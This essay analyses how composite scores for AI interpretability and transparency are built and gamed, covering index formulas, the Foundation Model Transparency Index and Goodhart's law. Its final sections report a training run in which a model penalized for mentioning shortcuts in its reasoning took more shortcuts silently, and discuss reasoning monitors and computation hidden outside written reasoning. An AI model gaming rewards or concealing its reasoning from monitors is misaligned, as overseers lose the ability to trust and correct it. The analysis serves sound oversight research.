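Model A ranks first under the equal-weight arithmetic mean because a high value on one indicator can compensate for a low value on another. A gain of 0.1 in readability offsets a loss of 0.1 in coverage, however little coverage is left. If readability has a weight of 0.2 and coverage a weight of 0.6, offsetting the same loss takes a gain of 0.3 in readability. The OECD points out that people usually choose weights to express how important an indicator is, but that in both kinds of mean the weights determine how much of one indicator makes up for a loss in another.

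A low score pulls down the geometric mean more than the arithmetic mean. If A's developer raised coverage from 0.1 to 0.2, the geometric mean would rise from 0.433 to 0.545. Raising readability from 0.9 to 1.0 would increase it only to 0.448. The arithmetic mean would rise by the same amount in both cases, so using it gives the developer less reason to work on the weakest point.

Another method, described by the OECD, avoids compensation altogether. It compares the candidates in pairs and adds up the weights of the indicators on which each one does better. A does better than both B and C on readability and faithfulness, so with equal weights it comes first. It would come first even if its coverage were zero, because the method ignores the size of the differences. Excluding compensation therefore doesn't guarantee that a serious weakness will affect the ranking.

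### Choosing a formula when the danger may be in the unexplained part

The equal-weight arithmetic mean is hard to defend for a safety rating because it gives the top rank to a model whose explanations leave out 90 percent of its behaviour. A fault like the one in the password example could easily be in that 90 percent.

Giving coverage a weight of 0.6 solves this problem but ranks C first, even though its faithfulness is only 0.3. A wrong explanation leaves behaviour as poorly understood as no explanation. If faithfulness is the share of explanations that are right, and this share is the same throughout the model, then the share of behaviour that people correctly understand is faithfulness times coverage. This product is 0.09 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.225 for C.

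An arithmetic mean can't represent interactions between indicators, whatever its weights, because it assumes that an improvement on one is worth the same regardless of the others. As a counterexample, the OECD cites experiments in which several acidifying pollutants together harmed plants much more than the sum of their separate effects. The value of readability also depends on other indicators. Making an explanation easier to read helps if the explanation is correct, but may only mislead more people if it is wrong.

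The geometric mean is therefore the better of the two formulas for this purpose, and B has the strongest case for ranking first. But 40 percent of B's behaviour is still unexplained, and no formula based on these three numbers can show whether that part is dangerous.

### Why a weight is not an influence

Even when designers agree on the weights, the indicators may not influence the ranking in those proportions. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, illustrate this with a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If publication scores have a variance of 7, the other two have variances of 1, and the three are uncorrelated, then publications account for 78 percent of the variance in the total and the others for 11 percent each. (The paper gives 1.6 percent for each of the others, but without correlations the shares must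 add up to 100.)

The dean could give all three scores the same variance, but the correlations between them would still affect how much each one influences the total. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 and neither correlates with publications, the squared correlation with the total is 0.66 for teaching and 0.23 for publications. Teaching then has almost three times the influence of publications, even though the weights are equal.

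Paruolo and colleagues measure an indicator's influence as:

Sᵢ = Var(E[y | xᵢ]) / Var(y)

Here y is the index, and E[y | xᵢ] is its average among cases with the same value of indicator xᵢ. Sᵢ is the share of the index's variance that would disappear, on average, if every case had the same value of xᵢ. When the relationship between xᵢ and the index is a straight line, Sᵢ equals their squared correlation. When indicators are correlated, the Sᵢ values can add up to more than 1.

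In the 2009 Human Development Index (HDI), the weights ranged from 11 percent for school enrolment to 33 percent for income and for life expectancy, but all four indicators had an influence on the index between 0.78 and 0.84. Paruolo and colleagues call such weights "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, two components had equal weights, but one had an influence of about two thirds and the other less than a tenth.

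Changing the weights often can't give each indicator its intended influence on the index. Paruolo and colleagues tried to calculate weights that would do this for five indices. In four of them, some of the weights had to be negative, which means the index would fall when those indicators improved.

An interpretability index could easily have the same problem. If competing models' scores have standard deviations of 0.02 for readability, 0.10 for faithfulness and 0.20 for coverage, and the three are uncorrelated, equal weights give them 1, 20 and 79 percent of the influence. An auditor might want coverage to count that much, but the published weights would not show that it does. If coverage scores vary so widely because the test is unreliable, measurement error would largely determine the ranking. Rescaling every indicator to the same variance would not help, since it gives an unreliable indicator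 as much influence as a reliable one. Two indicators that use the same language model as judge could also outweigh a third that doesn't, because their scores would tend to rise and fall together.

### The Human Development Index after 2010

In 2010, UNDP switched the HDI from an arithmetic to a geometric mean. Rodríguez, then head of research at the UN office that produces the index, defended the change in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010). A gain in one dimension now counts for more when a country's level in that dimension is lower, whereas under the old formula it counted the same at any level.

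Critics objected that the new formula made Africa look worse. Rodríguez replied that sub-Saharan Africa's average was 62.3 percent of the world's under the new formula and would have been 64.1 percent under the old one. He considered this difference too small to change the general picture. *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), from DRI, a research institute at New York University, accepts that the old formula was dubious but objects to the large downward revisions for many individual African countries.

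According to VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, the new formula also greatly reduced the value that the index implicitly gives to longer lives in poor countries. This is because a geometric mean responds to proportional changes. If a country's scaled income rises from 0.2 to 0.3, its scaled life expectancy can fall from 0.6 to 0.4 without changing the index, because 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.3 × 0.4. With UNDP's 2025 limits, a rise in annual income per person from about $380 to $730 therefore makes up for a loss of 13 years of life expectancy. Under an arithmetic mean, it would make up for 6.5 years.

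Rodríguez replied to critics that the HDI measures people's capabilities, so its trade-offs should not be read as the value of a life. That defense would not work for a score used to license AI models, because the score's trade-offs would decide which models pass. Under a geometric mean, model A could double its coverage from 0.1 to 0.2 while its faithfulness fell from 0.9 to 0.45, and its score would stay the same. A geometric mean penalizes low scores, but a developer could still trade away faithfulness for coverage.

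UNDP still uses an arithmetic mean within education to combine the schooling children can expect with the schooling adults have had. It lets a high value on one fully offset a low value on the other because many developing countries have adults with little schooling but are eager to get all their children into school. Benin's scaled values of 0.578 for children and 0.213 for adults average 0.396. An interpretability index could likewise average two tests of readability while limiting how far high readability can make up for poor coverage.

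### Why ratings of the same companies disagree

Several organizations might publish competing interpretability indices, as has happened with ESG ratings, which score companies on their environmental, social and governance performance. MIT Sloan, the business school, reports an average correlation of 0.61 among the ratings of five prominent agencies. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2019), in *Aggregate Confusion*, divided the disagreement among such agencies into three sources:

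- measurement, where agencies assess the same attribute in different ways: 56 percent
- scope, where they include different attributes: 38 percent
- weights: 6 percent

So most of the disagreement would remain even if these agencies agreed on weights. Changing the weights changed the winner among the three invented models, but only because every calculation used the same measurements. If another laboratory used a different SAE and measured A's coverage as 0.5 instead of 0.1, A would come first under both equal-weight means.

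Berg and colleagues also found that an agency's overall view of a company affects how it measures specific categories, much like the halo effect in ratings of teachers. An interpretability index could have the same problem if one panel of experts scored every indicator. Using different raters for different indicators would reduce this effect.

In a later summary, also titled *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg (2025) argues that disagreement will persist because ESG ratings, unlike credit ratings, have no single measurable outcome. An overall interpretability index also lacks one. Despite the disagreement, Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose forcing ESG agencies to use one standard method, because that would lock in an imperfect measure, invite manipulation and discourage research. They also find that the ratings still contain useful information, especially about the relationship with stock returns.

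### The case for publishing an index anyway

Supporters of composite indices argue that a single figure attracts journalists and policymakers who would never read a table of 20 indicators. Proponents of the Human Development Index (HDI) wanted countries to judge their progress by more than income. In 1992, the UN answered complaints about the quality of the HDI's data by writing that "this is an argument for improving the data, not abandoning the index".

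Another argument for a single index is that people have to combine the indicators anyway. A hospital that chooses between two models weighs readability against coverage, even if nobody writes down the weights. A published index at least lets others examine and criticize the weights. This is a good reason to publish them, but it doesn't show that every buyer should use the same ones.

Designers can also publish how much the results depend on their choices. In a sensitivity analysis, the OECD recalculated the Technology Achievement Index, which combines eight indicators such as patents and internet access, for 23 countries. With equal weights, South Korea came 5th by the arithmetic mean, 9th by pairwise comparison and 16th by the geometric mean. The OECD also recalculated the index many times with random combinations of scaling method, formula, weighting method and expert, sometimes leaving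 out an indicator. On average, countries moved almost three places from their original rank, and the choice of formula contributed the most to these shifts.

Designers can use such a simulation to publish a rank interval for each country, such as the range containing the middle 90 percent of its ranks. In the Technology Achievement Index, these intervals were generally narrow for countries near the top and bottom and wide for those in the middle. The OECD concluded that the index was not robust if the choices reflected real disagreement among experts. The ranking became much more stable when the analysts assumed that everyone had agreed on the arithmetic mean.

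The three invented models can be tested in the same way. If every set of weights is equally likely, the arithmetic mean ranks A first in 52 percent of cases, C in 40 percent and B in 8 percent. With the geometric mean, A and B each come first about 30 percent of the time and C about 40 percent. Every model can finish anywhere from first to third, so a single published ranking would be misleading. But if the designers agree that coverage should get at least half the weight, A comes last under both formulas, and a buyer could rely on that result without knowing the exact weights.

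Rank intervals cover only the choices the analysts thought to vary. For example, if nobody includes an indicator for hidden faults, the interval can be narrow even though the index doesn't measure them.

### Profiles, minimum scores and separate scores

A profile reports every indicator and leaves the combining to the reader. In an example from the OECD, Finland and Japan have similar totals on the Technology Achievement Index, at 74 and 70 out of 100, but Finland scores 19 on patents and 86 on internet access, while Japan scores 100 on patents and 21 on internet access. Paruolo and colleagues suggest not combining components when there are important trade-offs between them.

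A profile is enough to choose a model if one is at least as good as the others on every indicator. None of the three invented models meets that condition, so the buyer still has to decide which indicators matter most, and a hospital without specialists may find that difficult. Profiles also become hard to read when there are dozens of models and indicators.

Minimum scores make the decision simpler. If a regulator requires at least 0.5 on each indicator, A fails on coverage, C fails on faithfulness, and only B passes. High readability can't make up for low coverage. The regulator still needs a reason for each threshold, and if the minimum for coverage were 0.65, none of the three would pass. Measurement error matters more as the number of thresholds grows. A model with a 90 percent chance of passing each of three independent tests has only a 73 percent chance of passing them all. Minimum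 scores give no credit for exceeding them, but a regulator could use an index to rank the models that pass.

Another option is a separate score for each use. Someone who wants to know why a bank refused them a loan needs a readable, faithful explanation. An auditor looking for hidden faults needs explanations that are faithful and cover most of the model, even if they are hard to read. The table uses the geometric mean of the two indicators relevant to each person.

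| Score for | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loan applicant (readability and faithfulness) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| An auditor (faithfulness and coverage) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.47 |

A single overall score would hide the fact that Model A is the best choice for the applicant and the worst for the auditor. A score for one use is also easier to validate, because researchers can check whether it predicts a specific outcome. They could measure how much explanations help auditors find planted faults in many models, then choose the indicators and weights that best predict this benefit in models they haven't yet tested. The weights would then depend more on evidence than on the designers' opinions, although someone would still have to decide which faults to plant. For a use that nobody has studied, a buyer would have to use the profile instead.

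## What the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most developed attempt to rate AI companies with one number. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities have used it since 2023 to score companies that develop foundation models. These are large general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, that companies build other products on.

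The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators. A company gets a point for each item it discloses to the required standard:

score = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀, where each x is 0 or 1

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) divides its indicators into three domains. The 34 upstream indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, computing power, energy and money. The 30 model indicators cover its properties, capabilities, risks and release. The 36 downstream indicators cover how people use it and how the company monitors and restricts that use. Every indicator has the same weight, so a company can make up for silence about its training data by saying more about its usage policies.

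The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023), used public information that the researchers found themselves. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and settled disagreements by discussion, and companies then had two weeks to contest their scores. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024), the researchers asked companies to submit reports on all 100 indicators and published the final versions. In 2025, only seven companies submitted reports, so the researchers prepared reports on six others.

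| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 (Meta) | 85 (BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow, scored jointly) | 95 (IBM) |
| Lowest score | 12 (Amazon) | 33 (Adept) | 14 (xAI and Midjourney) |
| Who prepared the reports | Researchers | Companies | Companies for seven, researchers for six |

Writer followed IBM in 2025 with a score of 72, ahead of AI21 Labs (66), Anthropic (46), Google (41), Amazon (39), OpenAI (35), DeepSeek (32), Meta (31), Alibaba (26) and Mistral (18). One passage of the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only 46 and 31 are consistent with the published average. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), presents the December 2025 edition as the latest.

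### A perfect score for a model nobody understands

Few of the 2025 indicators come close to interpretability. One covers whether the company describes the model's architecture (how its parts are arranged) in detail. Another covers whether users can see the intermediate text the model produces before its answer, and a third covers whether the company has released the model's weights. None of the 100 indicators covers whether anyone can explain how the model computes its answers.

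IBM scored 95 out of 100, missing one point each for capabilities, safety mitigations, usage data, impact and acceptable use policy. It could therefore reach 100 without anyone learning more about how its Granite model works.

The index's designers wrote in 2023 that people sometimes use "transparency" to mean explaining a model's predictions, but that this "is not the subject of our work".

Some disclosures help people understand a model, but they count for little in the index. Outside researchers generally need a model's weights to train SAEs on its activations or search for its circuits. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta released the weights of the models assessed in 2025 and scored between 26 and 32. Writer scored 72, although it did not release its model's weights and was therefore less open to interpretability researchers than the other three companies.

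A company can also get a point without the public learning the fact in question. Since 2025, a company that lacks some information, such as the energy use of computers it rents, usually gets the point if it says so and names the party that has the information. This is fair to small companies and lets readers know whom to ask. But Writer disclosed that it lacks key information from the businesses that deploy its models, and it got all five points for usage data even though no company published detailed statistics on how much people used its model.

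### How much of the fall in 2025 was a change in conduct

The average fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, which looks like a sharp turn towards secrecy. Much of the fall is due to changes in which companies were in the index. The published scores allow a breakdown:

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 14 companies in 2024 | 57.9 |
| The nine scored in both years, in 2024 | 55.3 |
| The same nine in 2025 | 49.2 |
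| All 13 companies in 2025 | 40.7 |

The average score of the nine companies included both times fell by 6.1 points. The other 11 points of the overall decline came from replacing five developers that had averaged about 63 with four that averaged 21.5.

Even the 6.1 points may reflect changes in the index as well as in companies' conduct, because the researchers changed most of the indicators. In 2025, 55 were new, 36 were modified, split or merged versions of old ones, and only nine stayed the same. Some of the new standards are deliberately stricter. A company used to get a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even one as vague as "text generation". It now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of training. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore have lost points.

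All nine companies prepared their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025. The other seven companies' scores fell by only 1.9 points on average, but some changed much more. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI 14. The median change was a loss of 6 points.

Comparing what companies disclosed about the same topic in each year gives better evidence of growing secrecy. In 2024, AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Neither company disclosed that information in 2025. AI21 Labs also stopped reporting its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions, and Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. These examples do not depend on scoring, so it is reasonable to conclude that several companies became less open, although the 17-point fall is not a good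 estimate of how much less.

The 21-point rise between 2023 and 2024 is easier to interpret, because the indicators and scoring standards stayed the same. The eight developers in both editions rose by 19 points on average. The method of collecting information changed, so some of the rise could have come from companies pointing to documents that the researchers had missed. But Bommasani and colleagues recorded which information was new to the public, and that information contributed 14.2 points to the 2024 average, which would otherwise have been about 44. Most of the rise was therefore a real increase in what the public could find out, although companies made many of the disclosures in response to the index.

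### Who prepares the report, and for which model

In 2025, the seven companies that prepared their own reports averaged 54, and the six that did not averaged 25. Wan and colleagues offer two explanations. A company's own report can include unpublished information that outside researchers could not have found. Companies that decline to write a report may also be more secretive in general.

To separate these explanations, they looked at six indicators that cover inherently public things, such as open weights, terms of use and a change log. Preparing a report should make little difference to these. Companies with their own reports still scored higher, at 4.6 out of 6 compared with 3.5. This suggests that they are somewhat more open in general, but six indicators and 13 companies are too few to show how much of the 29-point gap this openness explains.

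Whether the remainder is an error depends on what the score is for. Information in a published report should count if the score is meant to measure how much the public can now learn about a company. But if it is meant to measure a company's usual openness, the score partly measures how much effort the company put into the index instead. Effort also mattered after the first draft. During the 2025 response period, companies clarified or updated their disclosures for an average of 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by an average of 9.7 points, with AI21 Labs gaining 19.

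The choice of model can also affect the score. The index rates each company on one flagship model. The researchers selected it in 2023, but in 2024 they let the companies choose, with guidance to consider cost, capabilities and social impact. The researchers acknowledged that a company might pick its most transparent model, and that they could not check whether it was the company's most significant one. Microsoft, for example, chose Phi-2, a small model with open weights. That may have been reasonable, but customers of Microsoft's other AI products could not assume the score applied to those products. Companies that submitted reports in 2025 again chose the model, this time in consultation with the researchers.

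### How far independent scorers agree

The two scorers agreed on 85.2 percent of decisions in 2023, 85.3 percent in 2024 and 89.4 percent in 2025. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.67 in 2023 and roughly 0.75 in 2025, as estimated from the published averages. The 2025 estimate is still below the minimum that Caban proposes, on a closely related measure, for deployment or compliance decisions.

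Those figures are for single indicators, and a company's total is more reliable. In 2025, the scorers initially disagreed on about 11 indicators per company. If each disagreement was equally likely to favour either scorer, most would cancel out, and the two totals for a company would typically differ by about 3 points. A difference of that size is far too small to confuse IBM with xAI, but it makes the order of Google (41) and Amazon (39) uncertain.

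Scorers can also agree and both be wrong if the report they read left something out. For the six companies without their own reports, Wan and colleagues searched for information themselves and compared their results with those of an AI agent built on Claude 4. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed for 13 indicators per company, and missed information that they had found for 8. The researchers checked the agent's findings by hand and used both sets. Not every finding would have changed a point, but a search by people alone, which the 2023 edition relied on, would have caused more error than the disagreement between scorers suggests.

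### The objection that the index distorts transparency

The most detailed criticism appeared days after the first edition, on the blog of EleutherAI, a research group that develops open AI models. Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) argued in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* that the index really measures how well a company documents a commercial product.

Their main example was BLOOMZ, a model from an open research collaboration led by Hugging Face. It scored 53 on the index, but 85 when the critics rescored it on the same indicators. They said the index had marked some information as missing, including who owned the computers used for training, when it was in the project's research papers. BLOOMZ also lost points on more than ten questions that they thought didn't apply to a research model that anyone can download. For instance, Hugging Face can't know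 how many people such a model affects, because nobody monitors the users. Some of the critics had worked on BLOOMZ or belonged to institutions that had, so their score is not neutral either. But a 32-point gap is hard to dismiss as ordinary scoring error, and much of it came from disagreement about what should count as transparency.

The critics' opposite example was GPT-4. OpenAI withheld the model's architecture, size, hardware, training data and training method from its technical report, yet GPT-4 scored 48 out of 100, including half the available points for methods and basic model properties. EleutherAI said GPT-4 would have scored 0 on an index designed for researchers. By the critics' count, only 3 of the 100 points were for access to a model's weights and training data, although outsiders cannot verify many of a company's claims without that access.

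Weighting the indicators equally hid this choice, because a topic counts for more if the designers split it into more indicators. The 2023 list had separate indicators for describing a model's limitations, demonstrating them and having a third party evaluate them. The critics regarded these as three levels of one answer. They also objected to giving points for writing about possible harms. They argued that a gun company that hands out pamphlets about firearm injuries may be doing something useful, but it is not being more transparent. They warned that companies with enough staff could raise their scores by producing documents of little value.

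The index team replied that releasing weights helps a developer on six indicators. The critics found that GPT-4 had earned five of those six points even though its weights were not released, so the reply did not answer their objection. The 2025 edition addressed some of the criticism. Companies must now publish an evaluation's code and prompts before claiming that outsiders can reproduce it, and new indicators cover releasing the code behind a model. But open weights, outside access to the training data, a description of the data detailed enough to replicate it, and code for training and running the model are together worth only 4 points.

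### What the index got companies to disclose

The best defence of the index is that in 2024 developers disclosed information that had not been public, on an average of 16.6 indicators each and 233 items in total. Some of it was specific and hard to obtain any other way. The company Writer revealed that it had trained its model on 1,024 high-end chips for 74 days, which used 812 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitted 207 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Aleph Alpha disclosed that only its own employees in Germany had prepared its training data. AI21 Labs published its first model card, a standard summary of a model's properties and limits, for Jurassic-2.

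These disclosures count against the prediction that the index would produce only worthless paperwork. An index's effect on a company's behaviour is usually hard to show, but companies released this information in reports written for the index. Journalists and researchers can also use the details in those reports without relying on the total score.

In 2025, the startups Writer and AI21 Labs scored well above Google, Amazon and Meta, contrary to the critics' fear that the largest companies would score highest. Effort clearly raises scores, but the companies with the most staff have not tried the hardest. Wan and colleagues note that the three top-scoring companies all sell mainly to businesses, which may demand more information because they take on some of a model's risks.

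The share of companies that submitted reports for the index when the researchers approached them fell from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and they received no score. The researchers scored xAI, Anthropic and four other companies even though these submitted no report. A company that expects a low score can therefore sometimes avoid one by declining, depending on how important the researchers consider the company.

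### Who needs the information

The critics also argued that transparency is valuable only as a means to an end, such as holding a company accountable. If so, the value of a disclosure depends on who receives it and what they can do with it, and a total that ignores this can mislead. Anthropic scored 46 and DeepSeek 32 in 2025, but the published agreement between their scores implies that they had only 15 points in common. Anthropic's other 31 points and DeepSeek's other 17 were for different disclosures. The table shows the share of points each company received on some of the main topics.

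| | Anthropic | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 0% | 44% |
| Model information | 25% | 75% |
| Safety mitigations in the model | 80% | 20% |
| Usage data | 60% | 0% |
| Monitoring after release | 57% | 0% |

The total scores don't show which company's disclosures would be more useful to a particular reader. A researcher studying how a model works would learn more from DeepSeek's disclosures and could also download the weights, while a hospital that wants to know how a company handles misuse or security incidents would learn more from Anthropic's.

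Some audiences also need information that should not be public. A regulator might need to know how a company protects its model from theft, but publishing those details would help thieves. The index gives no credit for confidential disclosure, which Bommasani and colleagues list as a limitation. They note that the EU AI Act separately specifies what developers must tell the government and what they must tell businesses that build on their models. A company could meet both requirements and still score poorly on the index.

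A transparency index would be easier to validate if it served a single audience, just as an interpretability score would be if it covered a single use. To test an index for hospitals, researchers could give purchasing staff several companies' disclosures and check whether the higher-scoring ones helped them spot unsuitable products. For an index aimed at interpretability researchers, the test could be whether the disclosed material helps outsiders find planted faults.

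## How developers could raise a score without becoming easier to understand

If licences or sales depended on an interpretability score, developers would have a reason to raise it. Some ways of raising it would make their models easier to understand, but others would change only the score.

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. Goodhart's law is better known in a later wording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

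### Four versions of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which optimizing a measure can make it stop tracking the goal it stands for.

The regressional variant can occur without bad behaviour. If M equals G plus random error, the highest-scoring models will tend to be those with the luckiest errors. Suppose competing models average 0.60 and the score's reliability is 0.4. The best estimate for a model that scores 0.80 is then 0.60 + 0.4 × (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.68. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this variant to choosing basketball players by height alone, and describes it as the easiest to beat because statistics can correct for it, as the calculation above does. The correction gives a better estimate but can't show which model is best.

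In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, optimization pushes the score into a range where its earlier relationship to interpretability no longer holds. Cutting an explanation from 200 words to 50 may make it easier to use, but a developer who keeps cutting to score higher on a test that rewards brevity will end up with an explanation like "noun", which is too short to be useful.

Causal failures occur when someone changes a thing that is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. Colin and colleagues found that people understood vision models better when the models' features were active only in small regions. A developer could train a model to have such features. But if something else, such as training on pictures of labelled objects, both confines features to small regions and makes models easier to understand, people might understand the new model no better than the old one.

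The adversarial variant involves a second party with its own goals. According to a story that may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward. Similarly, a developer who wants a licence more than an understandable model can exploit any of the other three failures to get the licence.

Developers could influence a score at six points. The table shows how good the evidence is for each.

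| Where the score can move | Evidence from other scores | Evidence from interpretability or transparency scores |
|---|---|---|
| Which model or version the developer submits | Documented on an AI leaderboard | Permitted in a transparency index, but no proof that anyone exploited it |
| Which measurements the developer reports | Documented in a university ranking | Settings change scores, but exploiting them is conjecture |
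| Tuning to public test items | Shown in an experiment | Conjecture |
| Training directly for a proxy | Shown in an experiment | Shown in research models, with mixed results |
| Leaving computation outside the measured part | | Documented as an accident, for written reasoning |
| Disclosing things that satisfy a checklist but inform nobody | | Alleged by critics of a transparency index |

### Choosing what to submit and what to report

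The website Chatbot Arena ranks models by having people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test many versions in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025.

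To see how much this could help, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them, so a company that published only the higher score would have gained several places by luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the site's organizers disputed parts of the study, but neither fact easily explains the gap between the identical copies.

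The size of this advantage is easy to estimate. If a score has random error with standard deviation s, the best of n independent attempts will on average exceed the true value by about:

- 1.16 s for 5 attempts
- 1.54 s for 10 attempts
- 2.0 s for 27 attempts

A developer could raise an interpretability score without making a second version of the model, by trying several corpora, explainers and SAEs on the same one. In the hypothetical study of 20 models, these choices and the remaining error gave a single score a standard deviation of about 0.046 around the model's true average. Reporting the best of ten independent combinations would add about 0.07. The developer could then typically get a model with a true average of 0.63 to a licensing threshold of 0.70 without publishing an inaccurate number.

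Developers can raise a score just as effectively by choosing which model is rated. The 2024 transparency index let companies make that choice, and an interpretability rating with the same rule would give them a reason to submit a small, simple model while selling a large one.

Some institutions have gone further and reported wrong figures. *U.S. News & World Report* ranked Columbia University tied for second among American universities in 2021, partly on data that Columbia supplied. Columbia had reported that 82.5 percent of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. In February 2022, Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor there, estimated from the university's class directory that the true figure was between 63 and 67 percent. Columbia later admitted to using outdated or incorrect methods and published a figure of about 57 percent. That September, U.S. News ranked it 18th.

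Thaddeus could check the figure because the directory was public. Nobody outside a company can recalculate an interpretability score without access to the model's activations, so similar errors could last much longer.

### Tuning to public test items

Singh and colleagues also measured how much a developer could gain from training on data that resembles the test. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for the same number of steps, changing only the share of training examples that came from Chatbot Arena. They then tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, with a language model as judge, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

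| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on the other test fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to the Arena. That conclusion may be too strong, because a chatbot could give much more helpful answers without knowing more facts. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive a model's answers are to typical users on typical questions. An interpretability score based on people's ratings of explanations could reward persuasiveness in the same way.

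Most interpretability tests also have public items. A developer that knew the corpus and the list of planted faults could concentrate on those and leave the rest of the model as obscure as before. Nobody has documented a developer doing this. Chen's counting rule did well without using the explanations, which shows that a public test can contain cues that make this possible, but Chen found no sign that the main scorer relied on them.

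Developers could also raise a score by tailoring explanations to the scoring rule. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) calls automated interpretability a clear case of Goodhart's law, because testing whether an explanation predicts a feature's activity doesn't check whether it distinguishes that feature from others. Broad labels such as "plural nouns" can therefore score well. In a public set of features that experts had labelled by hand, the paper found a collision rate of 82.1 percent, where a collision means that one explanation describes several features. The experts weren't trying to raise a score, so this is evidence that developers could exploit the weakness, not that anyone has. The paper leaves a similar test of automatically written explanations to future work.

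### Training for a proxy

A developer can also change the model itself until some measurable stand-in for interpretability improves. An experiment from another field shows what can go wrong. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a language model on legal questions with a reward for surface features of legal writing. The reward rose, but accuracy fell on all 16 tasks, reaching zero on nine of them.

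The researchers had designed a separate diagnostic to detect this problem, but it also failed. Its values ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 before training. Afterwards, nearly every answer scored about 0.99, and nearly all were wrong. The diagnostic used some of the same features as the reward, so training to increase the reward also raised the diagnostic's values.

The usual proxy for interpretability is sparsity, which means using few weights or few active features. Sparsity can distort the explanation even when the model stays the same. A cross-layer transcoder re-expresses a network's computation as sparse features, each of which can contribute to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested these transcoders on a toy logical model with a known computation. The transcoders could rewrite a multi-step calculation as a sum of single-step calculations.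 The resulting explanations matched the model's behaviour but misdescribed how the model produced it. A score that rewarded short chains of reasoning would rank the wrong explanation above the correct one.

### Leaving computation outside the measured part

Google accidentally produced the best-documented example. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that penalized the model for taking shortcuts, which are ways of getting a good grade on a training task without properly doing it. The penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning.

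According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words about shortcuts became 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning over the course of training. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

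If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26 percent, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. A score that counted suspicious phrases would have shown a large improvement.

OpenAI's monitorability measure would have shown the change. Suppose a monitor detects exactly the shortcuts the model mentions and correctly clears 90 percent of honest solutions. Its score, the share of shortcuts detected times the share of honest solutions cleared, would fall from 0.888 × 0.90 = 0.80 to 0.636 × 0.90 = 0.57. But this calculation requires a way to identify shortcuts without reading the reasoning. Google could look for them in the solutions, whereas a tester who wants to know a model's motives may have only the reasoning to check.

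Models can also do more of their computation outside their written reasoning, where a text-based score can't measure it, for reasons unrelated to any score. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the sequential reasoning typical of such models. If Astra's written reasoning stayed equally clear, a readability score would not change, even though the text would cover less of what the model does.

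The same thing could happen with measures of a model's internals. In a model like Steerling-8B, a developer could improve the labels on the named concepts while the residual contributed more to the outputs. This is conjecture. If it did happen, the requirement to report the residual for each output would reveal it.

### Disclosure that informs nobody

A company can also satisfy a transparency checklist with documents that tell readers little. Google published a safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model in 2025. An AI governance expert called the report "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). An index that checked only whether a safety report exists would have given Google credit for it.

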